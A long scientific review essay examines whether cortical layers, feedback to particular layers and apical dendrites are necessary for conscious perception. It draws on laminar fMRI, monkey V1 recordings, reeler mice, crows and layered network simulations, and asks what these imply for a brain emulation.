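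Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen and needs no surgery. In *Cortical depth profiles in primary visual cortex for illusory and imaginary experiences* (2024), Bergmann, Petro and colleagues used a powerful 7-tesla scanner to measure cubes of tissue 0.8 millimetres wide. Only a few of these cubes fit across the depth of the cortex. The researchers divided this depth into six equally spaced levels, but these do not correspond to the six anatomical layers, and neighbouring levels share some data.

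The main error in this method comes from the blood supply. Blood drains upwards through the layers into large veins at the surface, so activity in deep layers can add to the signal above them, and the signal is strongest near the top. The signal also reflects the energy that dendrites use, so a layer 5 cell with an active tuft can produce a signal far above its cell body.

### Late signals in monkey V1

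Self, van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from all layers of V1 while monkeys separated a textured figure from its background (*Distinct Roles of the Cortical Layers of Area V1 in Figure-Ground Segregation*, 2013). The response began in layers 4 and 6, 40 milliseconds after the image appeared. At about 70 milliseconds, the edges of the figure produced extra currents and firing in upper layer 4 and the superficial layers, which the researchers attribute to horizontal connections. About 30 milliseconds later, synaptic input arrived in layers 1, 2 and 5, where feedback connections terminate, and firing increased across the whole figure.

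This last stage is the signal Lamme considers so important. Its timing and layers suggest feedback but do not prove it. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* lists both feedback and horizontal connections as possible causes of such effects. Removing the higher visual areas provides stronger evidence. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 neurons still responded selectively to the angle of lines and to the edges of a figure after the removal, but no longer distinguished the figure as a whole from the background. The last stage therefore depends on higher areas. But the surgery removed their feedback to every layer, so it could not show whether the input to layer 1, layer 2 or layer 5 was essential.

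In van Kerkoerle and colleagues' 2017 experiment, two macaques looked at a central point while several curves appeared on a screen. They had to work out which curve was connected to the point and, after a delay, move their eyes to the circle at its end. The researchers lowered a probe 24 times into V1 in one monkey and 13 times in the other. They placed the image so that the neurons' receptive field contained the same piece of line whether that piece belonged to the correct curve or another one.

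The first response in V1 was the same whether the line belonged to the correct curve or the wrong one. In the analysed period, 200 to 750 milliseconds after the image appeared, neurons fired more when the line belonged to the correct curve. This difference was larger in the superficial and deep layers than in layer 4. When the researchers subtracted the currents for the wrong curve from those for the correct one, sinks remained in the superficial layers and in layer 5.

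In another version of the task, the curves disappeared after 150 milliseconds and the monkeys had to wait 600 milliseconds more before responding. One monkey still chose correctly in 90 per cent of trials and the other in 97 per cent. In every electrode penetration, V1 neurons fired more throughout the delay if the correct curve had been in their receptive field. The current sinks were in layers 1 to 3 and layer 5, almost the same profile as when the curves stayed in view. A control experiment showed that planning the eye movement could not explain the effect.

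The researchers then flashed a checkerboard over the location during the delay, which eliminated the difference in firing. The difference returned with the same profile about 200 milliseconds after the checkerboard disappeared. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues infer that higher areas probably stored the memory and restored the pattern in V1 through feedback, but they note that conclusive evidence would require causal experiments.

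Sinks in the upper layers and layer 5 also occurred when the screen showed only the central point, so they cannot be a specific sign of seeing something in front of one's eyes. The monkeys might have been experiencing a mental image of the curve, but they gave no report of it, and a monkey could not easily have given one. The profile is therefore better evidence of feedback than of any particular experience.

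The recordings also test the idea that feedback amplifies feedforward input. The difference in synaptic current was about the same size with and without a visible curve, but the difference in firing was larger when the curve was visible. A neuron that multiplies its feedforward input would behave this way, but so can a point neuron that adds its inputs and has a threshold. Suppose its firing rate equals its total input minus 10, or zero if the total is below 10. With a background input of 6, feedback of 5 raises the rate from 0 to 1. When a stimulus raises the feedforward input to 20, the same feedback raises the rate from 10 to 15. The finding is therefore compatible with the separate-input reading but doesn't favour it over simple addition.

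Some researchers also try to identify feedback by its rhythm. In 2014 van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from V1 and V4 while monkeys separated figures from backgrounds. According to *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, they found that fast gamma waves spread from layer 4 of V1 to the layers above and below, while slower alpha waves started in layers 1, 2 and 5. This suggests that gamma accompanies feedforward signals and alpha accompanies feedback.

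Later and parallel work complicates this division. Other teams found that the main sources of alpha waves differ between areas, with deep sources in V2 and V4 and superficial ones in the temporal lobe. In *Stimulus dependence of directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1*, Gieselmann, Thiele and van Rossum (2022) used stimuli of different sizes to separate feedforward from feedback signals. Large stimuli, which should recruit feedback, produced strong gamma waves that appeared to start in layer 5. An emulation could therefore reproduce the brain's rhythms without reproducing its feedback correctly.

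### Hidden, illusory and imagined content in human V1

Researchers can look in human V1 for content that the eyes did not supply. In 2015, Muckli and colleagues covered part of a photograph and scanned the part of V1 that represents the covered area. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell patterns of activity apart, to identify the scene. Petro and Muckli report that it could identify the scene only from activity in the superficial levels. A second scanning method that blurs less across depth gave the same result, so the veins are less likely to be responsible.

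Kok and colleagues reported an apparently conflicting result in 2016. When people saw an illusory shape, activity in V1 increased only in the deep layers.

Bergmann and colleagues compared illusions with mental imagery in the same people. Participants looked at a red or green disc, imagined one, or saw an illusion called neon colour spreading, in which partly coloured rings make a red or green square seem to lie between them. In one control image, a white outline weakened the illusion or made the square seem to lie behind it. In another, the researchers rotated the rings so that no square appeared. The first experiment included 16 people and the second 10, all selected for strong imagery.

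A classifier identified the imagined colour in about 60 per cent of cases (guessing would give 50 per cent), but only from the deepest level in the first experiment and the two deepest in the second. It identified the illusory colour in about 59 per cent of cases, but only from the second level below the surface. In the first experiment, the two results came from different parts of V1, because people imagined the disc in the centre of their view while the illusory edges lay further out. In the second, one edge of the illusion was moved to the centre, and the same difference in depth appeared within a single region.

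| Content | Did it look present? | Measure | Depth in V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene behind a cover (Muckli, 2015) | No | Classifier | Superficial |
| Illusory shape (Kok, 2016) | Yes | Average activity | Deep |
| Illusory colour (Bergmann, 2024) | Yes | Classifier | Superficial |
| Illusory colour with white outline (Bergmann, 2024) | Less clearly, or as if behind the outline | Classifier | Superficial, in the second experiment only |
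| Imagined colour (Bergmann, 2024) | No | Classifier | Deep |
| Real colour (Bergmann, 2024) | Yes | Classifier | All levels |

Bergmann and colleagues ask whether superficial feedback makes content look real, while deep feedback supports images that people can keep apart from what they see. In the superficial levels, a classifier trained on the illusory colours could also identify real ones, but one trained on imagined colours could not, which suggests that illusions share more with ordinary sight than imagery does. Yet information about a scene behind a cover also appears in the superficial levels, and people do not see that scene. Illusory shapes do look present, but Kok and colleagues found the related activity in the deep levels. Bergmann and colleagues also cite a study in which visual expectations increased activity only in deep layers, although strong expectations may cause hallucinations.

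The source of the feedback might explain the pattern better. Illusions probably depend on nearby visual areas, while imagery also involves the frontal and parietal lobes. Bergmann and colleagues expect nearby areas to send feedback mainly to the superficial layers and distant ones mainly to the deep layers. But Markov and colleagues traced connections in macaques and concluded that long-distance feedback ends mainly in layer 1, which would put feedback for imagery near the surface. Either human wiring differs from that of macaques, or feedback for imagery reaches the deep layers by a less direct route.

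Differences in method could explain the conflict over illusions. A classifier can detect differences that average activity misses. If two patches of V1 respond with strengths of 5 and 3 to red and 3 and 5 to green, their average is 4 for both colours, but a classifier can tell the colours apart. Kok and colleagues also used shapes defined by the orientation of their edges, whereas Bergmann and colleagues used colour. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

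Blood drainage is a less likely explanation for the contrast between illusion and imagery. It would favour the superficial levels in both conditions, but Bergmann and colleagues decoded imagined colours where the signal was weakest. Still, a classifier can fail at one depth even if the information is present there. Some participants showed signs of imagery in the superficial levels, and a weak effect is easy to miss with only 10 or 16 people.

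### Stimuli that people see and miss

None of these experiments compares seeing a stimulus with missing the same stimulus. The researchers changed the image or the task, so the layers might differ for reasons unrelated to consciousness. In binocular rivalry, by contrast, each eye receives a different image, and perception switches between them while both images stay the same. A mask can also be set so that people see a faint image on some trials and miss it on others.

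Studies that combine such comparisons with measurements by layer appear to be rare. In *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans*, Dykstra, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that researchers lack even a basic understanding of the mechanisms within cortical circuits that support consciousness, particularly in people. Bergmann and colleagues used binocular rivalry only to select participants by the strength of their imagery, since people with strong imagery tend to see the colour they have just imagined. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues used a mask, but they showed it after the curve had disappeared, to test memory.

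The monkey experiment included one comparison between successful and unsuccessful trials. When the monkeys had to remember parts of several curves before learning which one mattered, V1 neurons fired more during the delay if the monkey later chose correctly. This links V1 activity to how well the monkey remembered the curve, but not necessarily to whether it saw the curve, because a monkey may see a curve clearly and then forget it.

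Two studies cited in *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans* come closer. Heynckes and colleagues (2023) compared activity across the layers when attentive people detected a sound and when they missed it. Haarsma and colleagues (2023) studied false percepts, in which people report something that was not shown. They found that false percepts and cues about what to expect produced activity in different layers of the early visual cortex. If that result holds, feedback that carries an expectation can use different layers from the activity that accompanies a percept. But detecting something also changes what people attend to, remember and prepare to report, and a difference between layers could reflect any of these changes.

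Bachmann (2025), in *Context‐Sensitive Conscious Interpretation and Layer‐5 Pyramidal Neurons in Multistable Perception*, proposes using ambiguous images, which people can interpret in different ways while the features they see stay the same. If apical input selects the interpretation, changing the activity of the apical zone should affect which interpretation people see. Bachmann suggests comparing people who differ in the chemical mechanisms that regulate the apical zone and the zone near the cell body. Such a study would test a change in how people interpret an image, whereas rivalry and masking can make an image disappear.

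### Testing apical theories in people

Dykstra and colleagues argue that new methods make it possible to test apical amplification and dendritic integration theory in humans. No scanner can measure activity in a single human dendrite, so the proposal depends on combining imaging with detailed models of neurons. The long dendrites of neighbouring pyramidal cells run side by side, so their currents add up to electrical and magnetic signals that can be detected outside the head. Modellers can simulate these cells, send input to different layers and check which sequence of inputs reproduces the signal recorded from people.

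Fernandez Pujol and colleagues (2023), in *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, applied this approach to a brain response that accompanies noticing a sound. Their model supports an important role for layer 5 pyramidal neurons, but they acknowledge that direct evidence in people is lacking. They propose testing the model's predictions with high-resolution fMRI and with versions of electroencephalography and magnetoencephalography (MEG) that estimate depth. Such tests are needed because reproducing the signal in a model shows only that one set of inputs could have caused it, and other sets might fit equally well.

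Szul, Maspoli and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, later tested how well MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head, can estimate the depth of cortical signals. In *Multilayer MEG source modelling enables depth-resolved laminar inference in humans*, they simulated signals at 11 depths and tried to recover the depth from the magnetic field. With a strong signal and perfect alignment between head and sensors, they identified the exact depth at about 85 per cent of cortical locations. Alignment errors above about 2 millimetres made the estimates unreliable.

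In real recordings, the best estimate for V1 activity after an image appeared was layer 4 at around 60 milliseconds and the superficial layers between 79 and 104 milliseconds, as expected for a signal entering the cortex and spreading upwards. The result is encouraging for the method, but the experiment did not compare seen with unseen stimuli, so it doesn't test either theory.

In simulations by Szul and colleagues, the method also merged two equally strong sources at different depths into a single source somewhere between them. This weakness matters especially for these theories because apical amplification depends on two inputs arriving at different places on a cell at about the same time. In monkey V1, feedback produces sinks in the superficial layers and layer 5 together. If the analysis merged these, it might place the activity near layer 4 and make feedback look like feedforward input.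 Szul and colleagues recommend interpreting the result as the dominant depth at a given moment and suggest that other sensors might separate simultaneous sources.

### Why a correlate in one layer does not make the layer necessary

A layer profile best reveals a signal's route when researchers combine it with timing and an intervention. In the figure-ground experiments, the late sinks appeared where feedback axons end, and removing the higher areas abolished the corresponding response. Activity in the superficial layers alone would have been weak evidence of the route, because it has several proposed sources. Self and colleagues attribute some of it to horizontal connections and some to feedback, while Szul and colleagues attribute it to feedforward input spreading upward.

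Even if we knew for certain which route the signal took, that would not show that the layers where the route ends matter for experience. Feedback axons in a normal monkey always end in the same layers, so any process that depends on feedback will tend to produce current sinks in those layers. This would be true whether consciousness requires input at those depths or only requires the signal to reach the right cells.

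Activity in a layer can also result from perception. The upper layers of V1 send signals to higher areas, so they may become more active once a person has recognised a figure and started to examine it. Precisely timed interventions help with this problem. In *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012) used magnetic pulses to disrupt V1 and V2 at different moments while people viewed figures. Such pulses can show when these areas contribute to perception, but they affect the layers together.

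A more specific experiment would silence the feedback endings in layer 1 of V1 while leaving those in layer 5 active, and then do the reverse. If a monkey stopped seeing figures only when the layer 1 endings were silenced, input to layer 1 would be necessary for seeing them in that monkey's brain, though perhaps only because the tufts are there.

The recordings are therefore more useful for testing an emulation's function than for specifying its wiring. A model of V1 without layers could still produce the late figure-ground signal. It could not reproduce the current sinks in layers 1, 2 and 5, but only because it would have no depth at which to measure them.

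## Brains with disordered layers or none

Reeler mice and birds can help separate the role of a neuron's depth from the roles of its type and connections. In the mice, a mutation scatters neurons across the depth of the cortex, and birds have no six-layered neocortex at all. If feedback and conscious perception occur in such brains, neither requires cells to lie at particular depths, though both may still require connections between particular types of cell. However, it is not easy to establish either that feedback works in these animals or that they have experiences.

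### How the reeler cortex differs

Reeler mice lack reelin, a protein that guides young neurons to their places. In *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional*, Pielecka-Fortuna, Wagener and colleagues (2014) stained V1 for genes that are normally active in particular layers. Cells that should have formed layer 6 were most common near the surface, and those meant for layers 2 and 3 were most common in the lower half, but both occurred at every depth. Researchers had long believed that the layers were simply inverted. Axons from the lateral geniculate nucleus still seemed to reach the cells meant for layer 4, wherever those cells were.

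The area of cortex that receives signals from the whiskers normally has a cluster of layer 4 cells, called a barrel, for each whisker. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (Guy and Staiger, 2017) reports that equivalent clusters form at various depths in reeler mice and preserve the map of the whiskers. These cells receive weaker input from the thalamus than usual, but stronger excitation between cortical cells, weaker inhibition or both compensate for it. The reeler cortex therefore differs from a normal one in the strength of its excitation or inhibition, as well as in the position of its cells.

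Guy and Staiger conclude that "layers as such have no function" in processing information. They allow that layers may save wiring or help signals arrive together. At a typical conduction speed of 1.3 metres per second, an extra millimetre of axon delays a signal by about 0.77 milliseconds. If one axon is a millimetre longer than usual and its neighbour a millimetre shorter, their signals arrive about 1.5 milliseconds apart. This gap is small compared with the 20 to 30 milliseconds within which inputs to the two ends of a layer 5 cell can combine, though delays might build up over several synapses. In an emulation, a programmer could set each delay directly.

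### What reeler mice can see and do

Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues found normal maps of the visual field in reeler V1. The mice also turned their heads to follow moving stripes as fine as normal mice could follow, about 0.4 cycles per degree. This reflex depends on structures below the cortex, so it is weak evidence about layers. Closing one eye for a week provided a better test, because the reflex then improves in the open eye, and this improvement depends on the visual cortex. The improvement was 20 per cent in reeler mice and 19 per cent in normal ones.

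The researchers also trained mice to swim towards horizontal stripes, which marked a hidden platform, and away from vertical ones. Reeler mice learned this about as quickly as normal mice and still remembered it two months later. But when the researchers made the angles of the two sets of stripes more alike, reeler mice needed a difference of 27 degrees to choose correctly, while normal mice needed only 11. The comparison involved just four reeler mice and five normal ones.

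Disordered layers might explain this deficit, but reeler mice also have abnormal retinas. According to Guy and Staiger, early recordings from reeler V1 found more neurons than usual without a preferred orientation, and more with very broad receptive fields. These differences may reflect a different mix of sampled cells, because depth is a poor guide to cell type in a reeler mouse. Physiologists avoided this problem by studying V1 cells that project to the superior colliculus, which they can identify by stimulating the cells' axons there. These cells lie in layer 5 in normal mice and at every depth in reeler mice, but their responses to moving stimuli were much the same in both.

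Other senses also work well. Guy and Staiger cite experiments in which reeler mice found hidden food by smell and, after a slow start, learned a maze as well as normal mice. Simanaviciute, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Whisking Behaviour Reveals Stronger Evidence of Habituation in Homozygous Reeler Mice*, filmed nine reeler and nine normal mice as they explored an object. After touching it, both groups slowed their whiskers and drew them closer together, which mice do to improve the signals they receive.

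These abilities make it unlikely that ordinary perception requires cells to be in their usual layers. They are less informative about recurrent processing theory, because none of the tests required a mouse to separate a figure from its background, which Lamme considers central to conscious seeing. It would be more useful to look for the late figure-ground signal in reeler V1 and check whether silencing the higher visual areas removes it.

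### Feedback and apical dendrites in reeler mice

Feedback connections do form in the reeler cortex. *Afferent and efferent connections of the striate and extrastriate visual cortex* (1982) used tracing to show two-way connections among V1 and two neighbouring visual areas, linking points that represent the same part of the visual field. The pattern was indistinguishable from that in normal mice. *Interhemispheric neocortical connections of the corpus callosum in the reeler mutant mouse* (1976) reports that connections between the hemispheres also keep their usual map, although most of the cells that send them lie deep in the cortex instead of near the surface.

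Tracing does not show whether this feedback still has an input of its own, but two studies of individual cells partly answer this. For *Repetitively burst-spiking neurons in reeler mice*, Staiger, Sachkova and colleagues (2022) recorded from the large bursting cells that normally occupy the lower part of layer 5. In the whisker area of reeler mice, most of these cells were in the top third of the cortex. The 17 reeler cells fired bursts much like those of 11 normal cells. The researchers could reconstruct only five of the reeler cells. The dendrites of these five had about the normal total length but pointed upwards, sideways or at an angle. The researchers triggered the bursts by injecting current into the cell body, so they did not test whether input to the apical dendrite could turn a single spike into a burst.

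Ichikawa (2025), in *Two patterns in apical dendrite extensions of projection neurons within cerebral cortex*, measured where apical dendrites end in the motor cortex. In normal mice, the longest apical branches of cells that project to the spinal cord ended in the top sixth of the cortex. In reeler mice, 42 per cent ended there and another 38 per cent in the next sixth, even though the cell bodies were scattered. For cells that project to the opposite hemisphere, half of the longest apical branches ended in the top sixth in normal mice, but in reeler mice the ends were spread through the cortex and were most common near the middle.

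Ichikawa and Staiger's team both suggest that the dendrites grow towards the axons that should contact them. If so, feedback might still reach a separate part of the cell, only at a different depth. The reeler mouse would then be close to the experiment needed to distinguish the full-layer reading from the separate-input one. The cells that project to the opposite hemisphere have apical dendrites that end at unusual depths, and optogenetic circuit mapping in slices of reeler cortex could show whether feedback reaches them. Until then, a reeler mouse that sees well is evidence against the need for normal layers, but it cannot show whether separate inputs are necessary.

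### Other effects of losing reelin

Reelin also affects synapses and dendrites in animals whose neurons are in the right places. *Reelin Functions, Mechanisms of Action and Signaling Pathways During Brain Development* notes that mice with only one working copy of the reelin gene have normally placed neurons but abnormal dendrites. It also describes experiments in which disrupting reelin's signalling pathway after development reduced two types of ion channel at the far end of apical dendrites. However, *Distal Dendritic Enrichment of HCN1 Channels in Hippocampal CA1* reports that deleting the gene in adult mice did not change the distribution of one of these channel types in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

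Guy and Staiger proposed separating the effects of missing reelin from those of disordered layers by comparing reeler mice with mice that lose reelin only as adults, after their layers have formed. A problem found in both groups would probably come from the missing protein, and one found only in reeler mice would probably come from the disordered layers. But Manso, Masachs and colleagues (2026), in *Adult inactivation of the Reln gene leads to disruption of cortical lamination*, found that losing reelin in adulthood also disturbs the layers. When they removed it from young adult mice, neurons from layers 2 and 3 moved into layer 1, where much feedback arrives. Some brain rhythms also weakened and long-term memory worsened, but either the missing protein or the displaced neurons could be responsible.

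These complications make deficits harder to interpret than preserved abilities. If a reeler mouse judges orientation poorly, the cause could be its layers, its synapses or its eyes. But if it learns a visual task normally despite these changes, normal layers were not necessary for learning that task. The brain may still have compensated in ways that an emulation would not. Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues found, for example, that closing one eye changes the visual cortex of adult reeler mice as readily as it does in young normal mice. An emulation made by copying an adult brain and then scrambling its wiring would have no such period of adjustment.

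People with disordered cortical layers could provide better evidence about experience, because they can describe what they see. Simanaviciute and colleagues mention that researchers have proposed reeler mice as a model of type 2 lissencephaly, a malformation of the human brain. If someone with such a malformation reported normal visual experience, researchers would still need to know whether the person's visual cortex was disordered and whether the experience depended on that tissue.

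### Feedback in the bird pallium

Most of a bird's pallium, the forebrain region that corresponds to the cortex, consists of clusters of neurons instead of six stacked layers. According to Guy and Staiger, neurons in the auditory pallium that receive input from the thalamus share a marker gene with layer 4 of the mammalian cortex, and those that send output to the brainstem share one with layer 5. Signals also pass through the clusters in an order similar to that of the cortical layers.

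In 2020 Stacho and colleagues described a more detailed resemblance between the bird brain and cortex. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* summarises their finding that the sensory pallium contains a repeating column-like circuit. Long-range axons cross these columns, connecting them with each other and with areas for memory, movement and higher cognition. The resemblance is limited to the sensory pallium, and one part of it, the Wulst, has layers.

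Birds also have connections in both directions between visual areas. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced such connections between two areas of the pigeon pallium and found that one direction was stronger. *Conscious birds* points out that recurrent processing theory also requires neurons to exchange signals through these connections during perception, which tracing cannot establish.

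Tracing connections cannot show whether bird neurons have anything that works like an apical tuft. An equivalent could be any separate site for feedback on a neuron, even one that doesn't rise towards the surface of the brain, or a small circuit with the same effect. Physiologists could look for one by checking whether a bird neuron's response to feedforward and feedback input together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone.

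### Crows that report faint stimuli

*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes a 2020 experiment in which Nieder and colleagues tested whether a bird's neurons follow what the bird reports seeing or only what reaches its eyes. They trained two carrion crows to indicate whether a stimulus had appeared, and made some stimuli so faint that the birds sometimes missed them. After a short delay, a cue showed the crow how to respond, so it could not prepare a particular movement when the stimulus appeared.

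The researchers recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an area with a role similar to that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* describes two kinds of neural activity. In the early kind, an example neuron fired about 225 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, but only when the stimulus was easy to see. The later kind, between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds, varied with the crow's response. An example neuron with this later activity also fired during false alarms, when the crow responded as if it had seen something although nothing was there.

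In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021) infers that birds can produce the neural computations for consciousness in much the same way as primates. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* objects that the crows decided whether a stimulus was present, which is not the same as reporting an experience. A smoke detector also misses faint smoke and sometimes goes off without any, so misses and false alarms don't require experience. This objection would apply equally to mice that lick when they detect a touch and to monkeys that look towards a figure, so someone who accepts those reports as evidence of experience needs another reason to reject the crows'.

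Even if the crows consciously saw the stimuli, the experiment provides little evidence about feedback in their sensory areas. The NCL is an associative area. Kersten, Moll and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* that it has connections with several senses, and found that it receives input from the hippocampal region. According to recurrent processing theory, conscious seeing requires only the sensory areas, so the late activity in the NCL could reflect a decision made after the experience.

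The NCL recordings are more informative about layers. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* reports signals in the NCL that distinguish attended from unattended colours, and concludes that voluntary attention does not require neocortical layering. The same reasoning applies to the crows' decisions about faint stimuli, but it applies to consciousness only if one accepts that the birds are conscious.

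### What birds imply for each reading

Someone who believes that consciousness depends on the apical dendrites of mammals can respond to the evidence from birds in several ways. One is to suggest that birds have an equivalent arrangement, with separate sites for feedforward and feedback signals but no six-layered cortex. The separate-input reading could then still be true, but six layers could not be a general requirement for consciousness. The full-layer reading could still be true of mammals, but its supporters would have to explain why the depth of an input matters in mammals if it doesn't in birds.

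Birds might instead be conscious by other means. This is compatible with Marvan and colleagues' claim, which concerns full human perceptual experience. Separate inputs would then not be necessary for all consciousness, and the any-feedback reading could be correct for birds if ordinary feedback makes them conscious. A simplified human emulation would still not necessarily be conscious, because removing the apical mechanism from a copy of a human brain does not give it whatever mechanism birds use.

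Birds may also not be conscious, in which case all three readings remain possible. But it would be circular to deny them consciousness only because they lack the mammalian arrangement. An independent reason would be evidence that birds lack an ability that depends on conscious perception in people. The available data do not favour one theory of consciousness over another. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, they seem consistent with recurrent processing theory and two of its main rivals.

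## Simulations that vary layers and dendrites

Reeler mice and birds differ from ordinary mammals in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. In a computer model, a researcher can change only where feedback arrives or what kind of neuron receives it. But the model produces firing rates and electrical currents, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same rates and currents.

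### Two rules that can give the same answer

A small example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows the difficulty. A V1 neuron receives feedforward input *F* and feedback *B*, and its threshold is 4. If the neuron is additive, both inputs count equally:

*r* = max(0, *F* + *B* − 4).

If the neuron is modulated, feedback doubles its response to feedforward input:

*r* = max(0, *F* − 4) × 2 with feedback, or × 1 without it.

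| Feedforward *F* | Feedback *B* | Additive neuron | Modulated neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 4 |

Feedback raises the response of both neurons from 6 to 12 when the stimulus is strong (*F* = 10), so an experimenter who used only that stimulus could not tell them apart. With the weaker stimulus, feedback adds 6 to the first neuron's response but only 1 to the second's.

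Removing the stimulus altogether may not show which rule a neuron follows, even though only the additive neuron still fires at *F* = 0. Marvan and colleagues allow apical input to drive cells on its own in dreams and imagery, so a neuron that fires without a stimulus could still be modulated at other times. Feedback may also drive V1 cells during ordinary vision. *The cortical microcircuitry of predictions and context*, by Muckli, Petro and colleagues, describes experiments in which monkeys and mice looked at partly covered scenes. V1 neurons whose receptive fields lay behind the cover still carried information about the scene. In monkeys, this information appeared less than 20 milliseconds later than in neurons that received the scene directly. A model neuron that strictly followed the second rule would stay silent if its receptive field were covered.

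Another test, based on the last row of the table, is to swap the two inputs. The additive neuron gives 12 whether the larger input comes from below or above. The modulated neuron gives 12 in one case and 4 in the other, so feedback affects it differently than input from below does.

Multiplication alone does not guarantee this difference. Suppose a neuron's firing rate doubles with each extra unit of total input, so that *r* = 2^(*F* + *B*) = 2^*F* × 2^*B*. One unit of feedback then doubles the response to any stimulus, but swapping *F* and *B* does not change the firing rate, so the neuron still fails the separate-input reading.

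A point neuron can also follow the second rule. The programmer labels each synapse as feedforward or feedback, sums the two groups separately and multiplies the results. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* reports that active apical dendrites help combine the two signals in mouse V1, but a program needs only a second variable to do this. Modulation therefore does not require modelling a dendrite's shape or the layer where it ends.

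### What a layer is in a network of point neurons

Potjans and Diesmann (2014) published the best-known layered model of this kind, which represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface. It has about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, and it runs on a modern laptop. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reviews what other researchers have done with it.

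Potjans and Diesmann wanted to know how the network's structure shapes its activity, so they made the neurons as uniform as possible. Every neuron follows the same equation, and inhibitory neurons differ from excitatory ones only in the sign and strength of their output. The layers are distinguished by an 8 × 8 table of the probabilities that a neuron in one population contacts a neuron in another.

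A layer in this model is therefore a row and a column in a table. Renaming layer 5 "population C" while keeping its connections would leave every neuron's firing times unchanged. Removing the layers would mean merging the populations into one excitatory and one inhibitory group, with four connection probabilities. The activity would then change because the wiring had changed, not because the neurons had lost their depth.

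The model also has no layer 1. According to INM-6's *Model description*, its eight populations are one excitatory and one inhibitory population in each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. Feedback that would end in layer 1 of a real cortex has to go directly to populations whose dendrites would reach that layer, mainly the excitatory cells of layers 2/3 and 5, where it arrives at the same point as all their other input. The model can preserve which cells receive feedback, but it leaves out the dendritic tuft and the inhibitory neurons of layer 1.

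Even so, such a network can produce some of the effects associated with apical dendrites. Wagatsuma and colleagues connected two copies of the model to study attention, with sensory signals arriving in layer 4 and signals from higher areas arriving in the superficial and deep layers. Plesser and colleagues report that the combined model reproduced two effects at once, with attention to a place multiplying the neurons' responses and attention to a feature adding to them. The multiplication came from the network's behaviour, not from dendrites.

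The layers also let Wagatsuma and colleagues predict that attention would affect some layers more than others. Their later model has three types of inhibitory neuron but no layers, so it cannot predict differences between layers. It links one type to fast gamma rhythms and another to slower beta rhythms, in agreement with recordings, and it reproduces an effect of attention on gamma rhythms. For attention, then, layers were useful for explaining recordings made at different depths but were not needed to reproduce this effect on gamma rhythms.

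A network's activity depends on its types of neuron as well as its wiring. When Antonio Roque's group kept the original connections but gave different populations different kinds of point neuron, the network's spontaneous activity changed substantially. Making the neurons behave partly at random had no notable effect. A copy with perfect layer-specific wiring could therefore still behave unlike the original if it had the wrong types of neuron.

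### Layered wiring against controls

Comparing a layered network with an unlayered one is fair only if they are otherwise alike. In *A Statistical Analysis of Information-Processing Properties of Lamina-Specific Cortical Microcircuit Models* (2007), Haeusler and Maass compared a layered circuit with several control circuits that had the same components and overall numbers of connections but lacked the layer-specific pattern. They fed streams of spikes into layer 4 and layers 2/3 and found that simple readout neurons could extract information better from the layered circuit's activity than from the controls', in tasks such as combining the two streams.

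This is evidence that layer-specific wiring can help with computation, but it does not show that cells need to lie in layers. The model used point neurons, so the advantage had to come from the pattern of connections. Using two anatomical wiring maps, Haeusler, Schuch and Maass found in 2009 that a key part of this pattern was how the number of connections varied from neuron to neuron. A modeller could keep that variation in a network with no spatial arrangement. The tasks tested memory and the merging of signals, which a system might manage without any conscious experience.

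Moreni and colleagues studied feedback more directly in *Cell-type-specific firing patterns in a V1 cortical column model depend on feedforward and feedback-driven states*, modelling a column of mouse V1 with pyramidal cells and three types of inhibitory neuron. Feedforward input increased activity in the column as a whole, while feedback reduced it. The same model neurons can respond in opposite ways to the two signals because each signal reaches a different mixture of cells. This contrast would probably disappear if a modeller moved all the feedback to the excitatory cells of layer 4, but it should survive if the feedback kept its original target cells and only their depth changed.

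In models of several areas, layered wiring is also not enough to make feedback travel realistically. Plesser and colleagues describe a network of all the vision-related areas in one hemisphere of the macaque cortex, with a layered microcircuit for each area. Activity spread mostly down the visual hierarchy, as in recordings, but in strongly synchronized bursts, and some populations were silent or far too active. The modellers then divided each layer of each area into clusters of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Signals travelled much more reliably in both directions, and firing rates became plausible in every area. Both versions had layers, so the improvement came from the balance of excitation and inhibition within the clusters.

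### Which dendrites the inputs reach

Rimehaug and colleagues could test whether the position of a synapse on a cell matters, because many neurons in their model of mouse V1 have dendrites. This can't be tested with point neurons alone. They checked whether the model matched both the firing rates and the current sinks and sources at each depth in recordings from mice that saw a bright flash.

The simulations first needed a typical pattern to match. In most of the 44 mice with usable recordings, a brief sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash. A longer sink followed in layers 5 and 6 from about 50 milliseconds, and another in layers 1 to 3 from about 60. The main pattern extracted from all the mice accounted for half of the variation between them. One of the example mice had the early sink in layer 4 but lacked the later sinks and sources, although it presumably saw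 the flash too.

They scored the match by calculating how much work it would take to turn one pattern of sinks and sources into the other, as if moving piles of earth. A sink in the wrong layer or at the wrong time therefore worsens the score in proportion to how far it has to move. The score doesn't depend on the overall strength of the currents, so a model can score well even if its currents are too strong or too weak.

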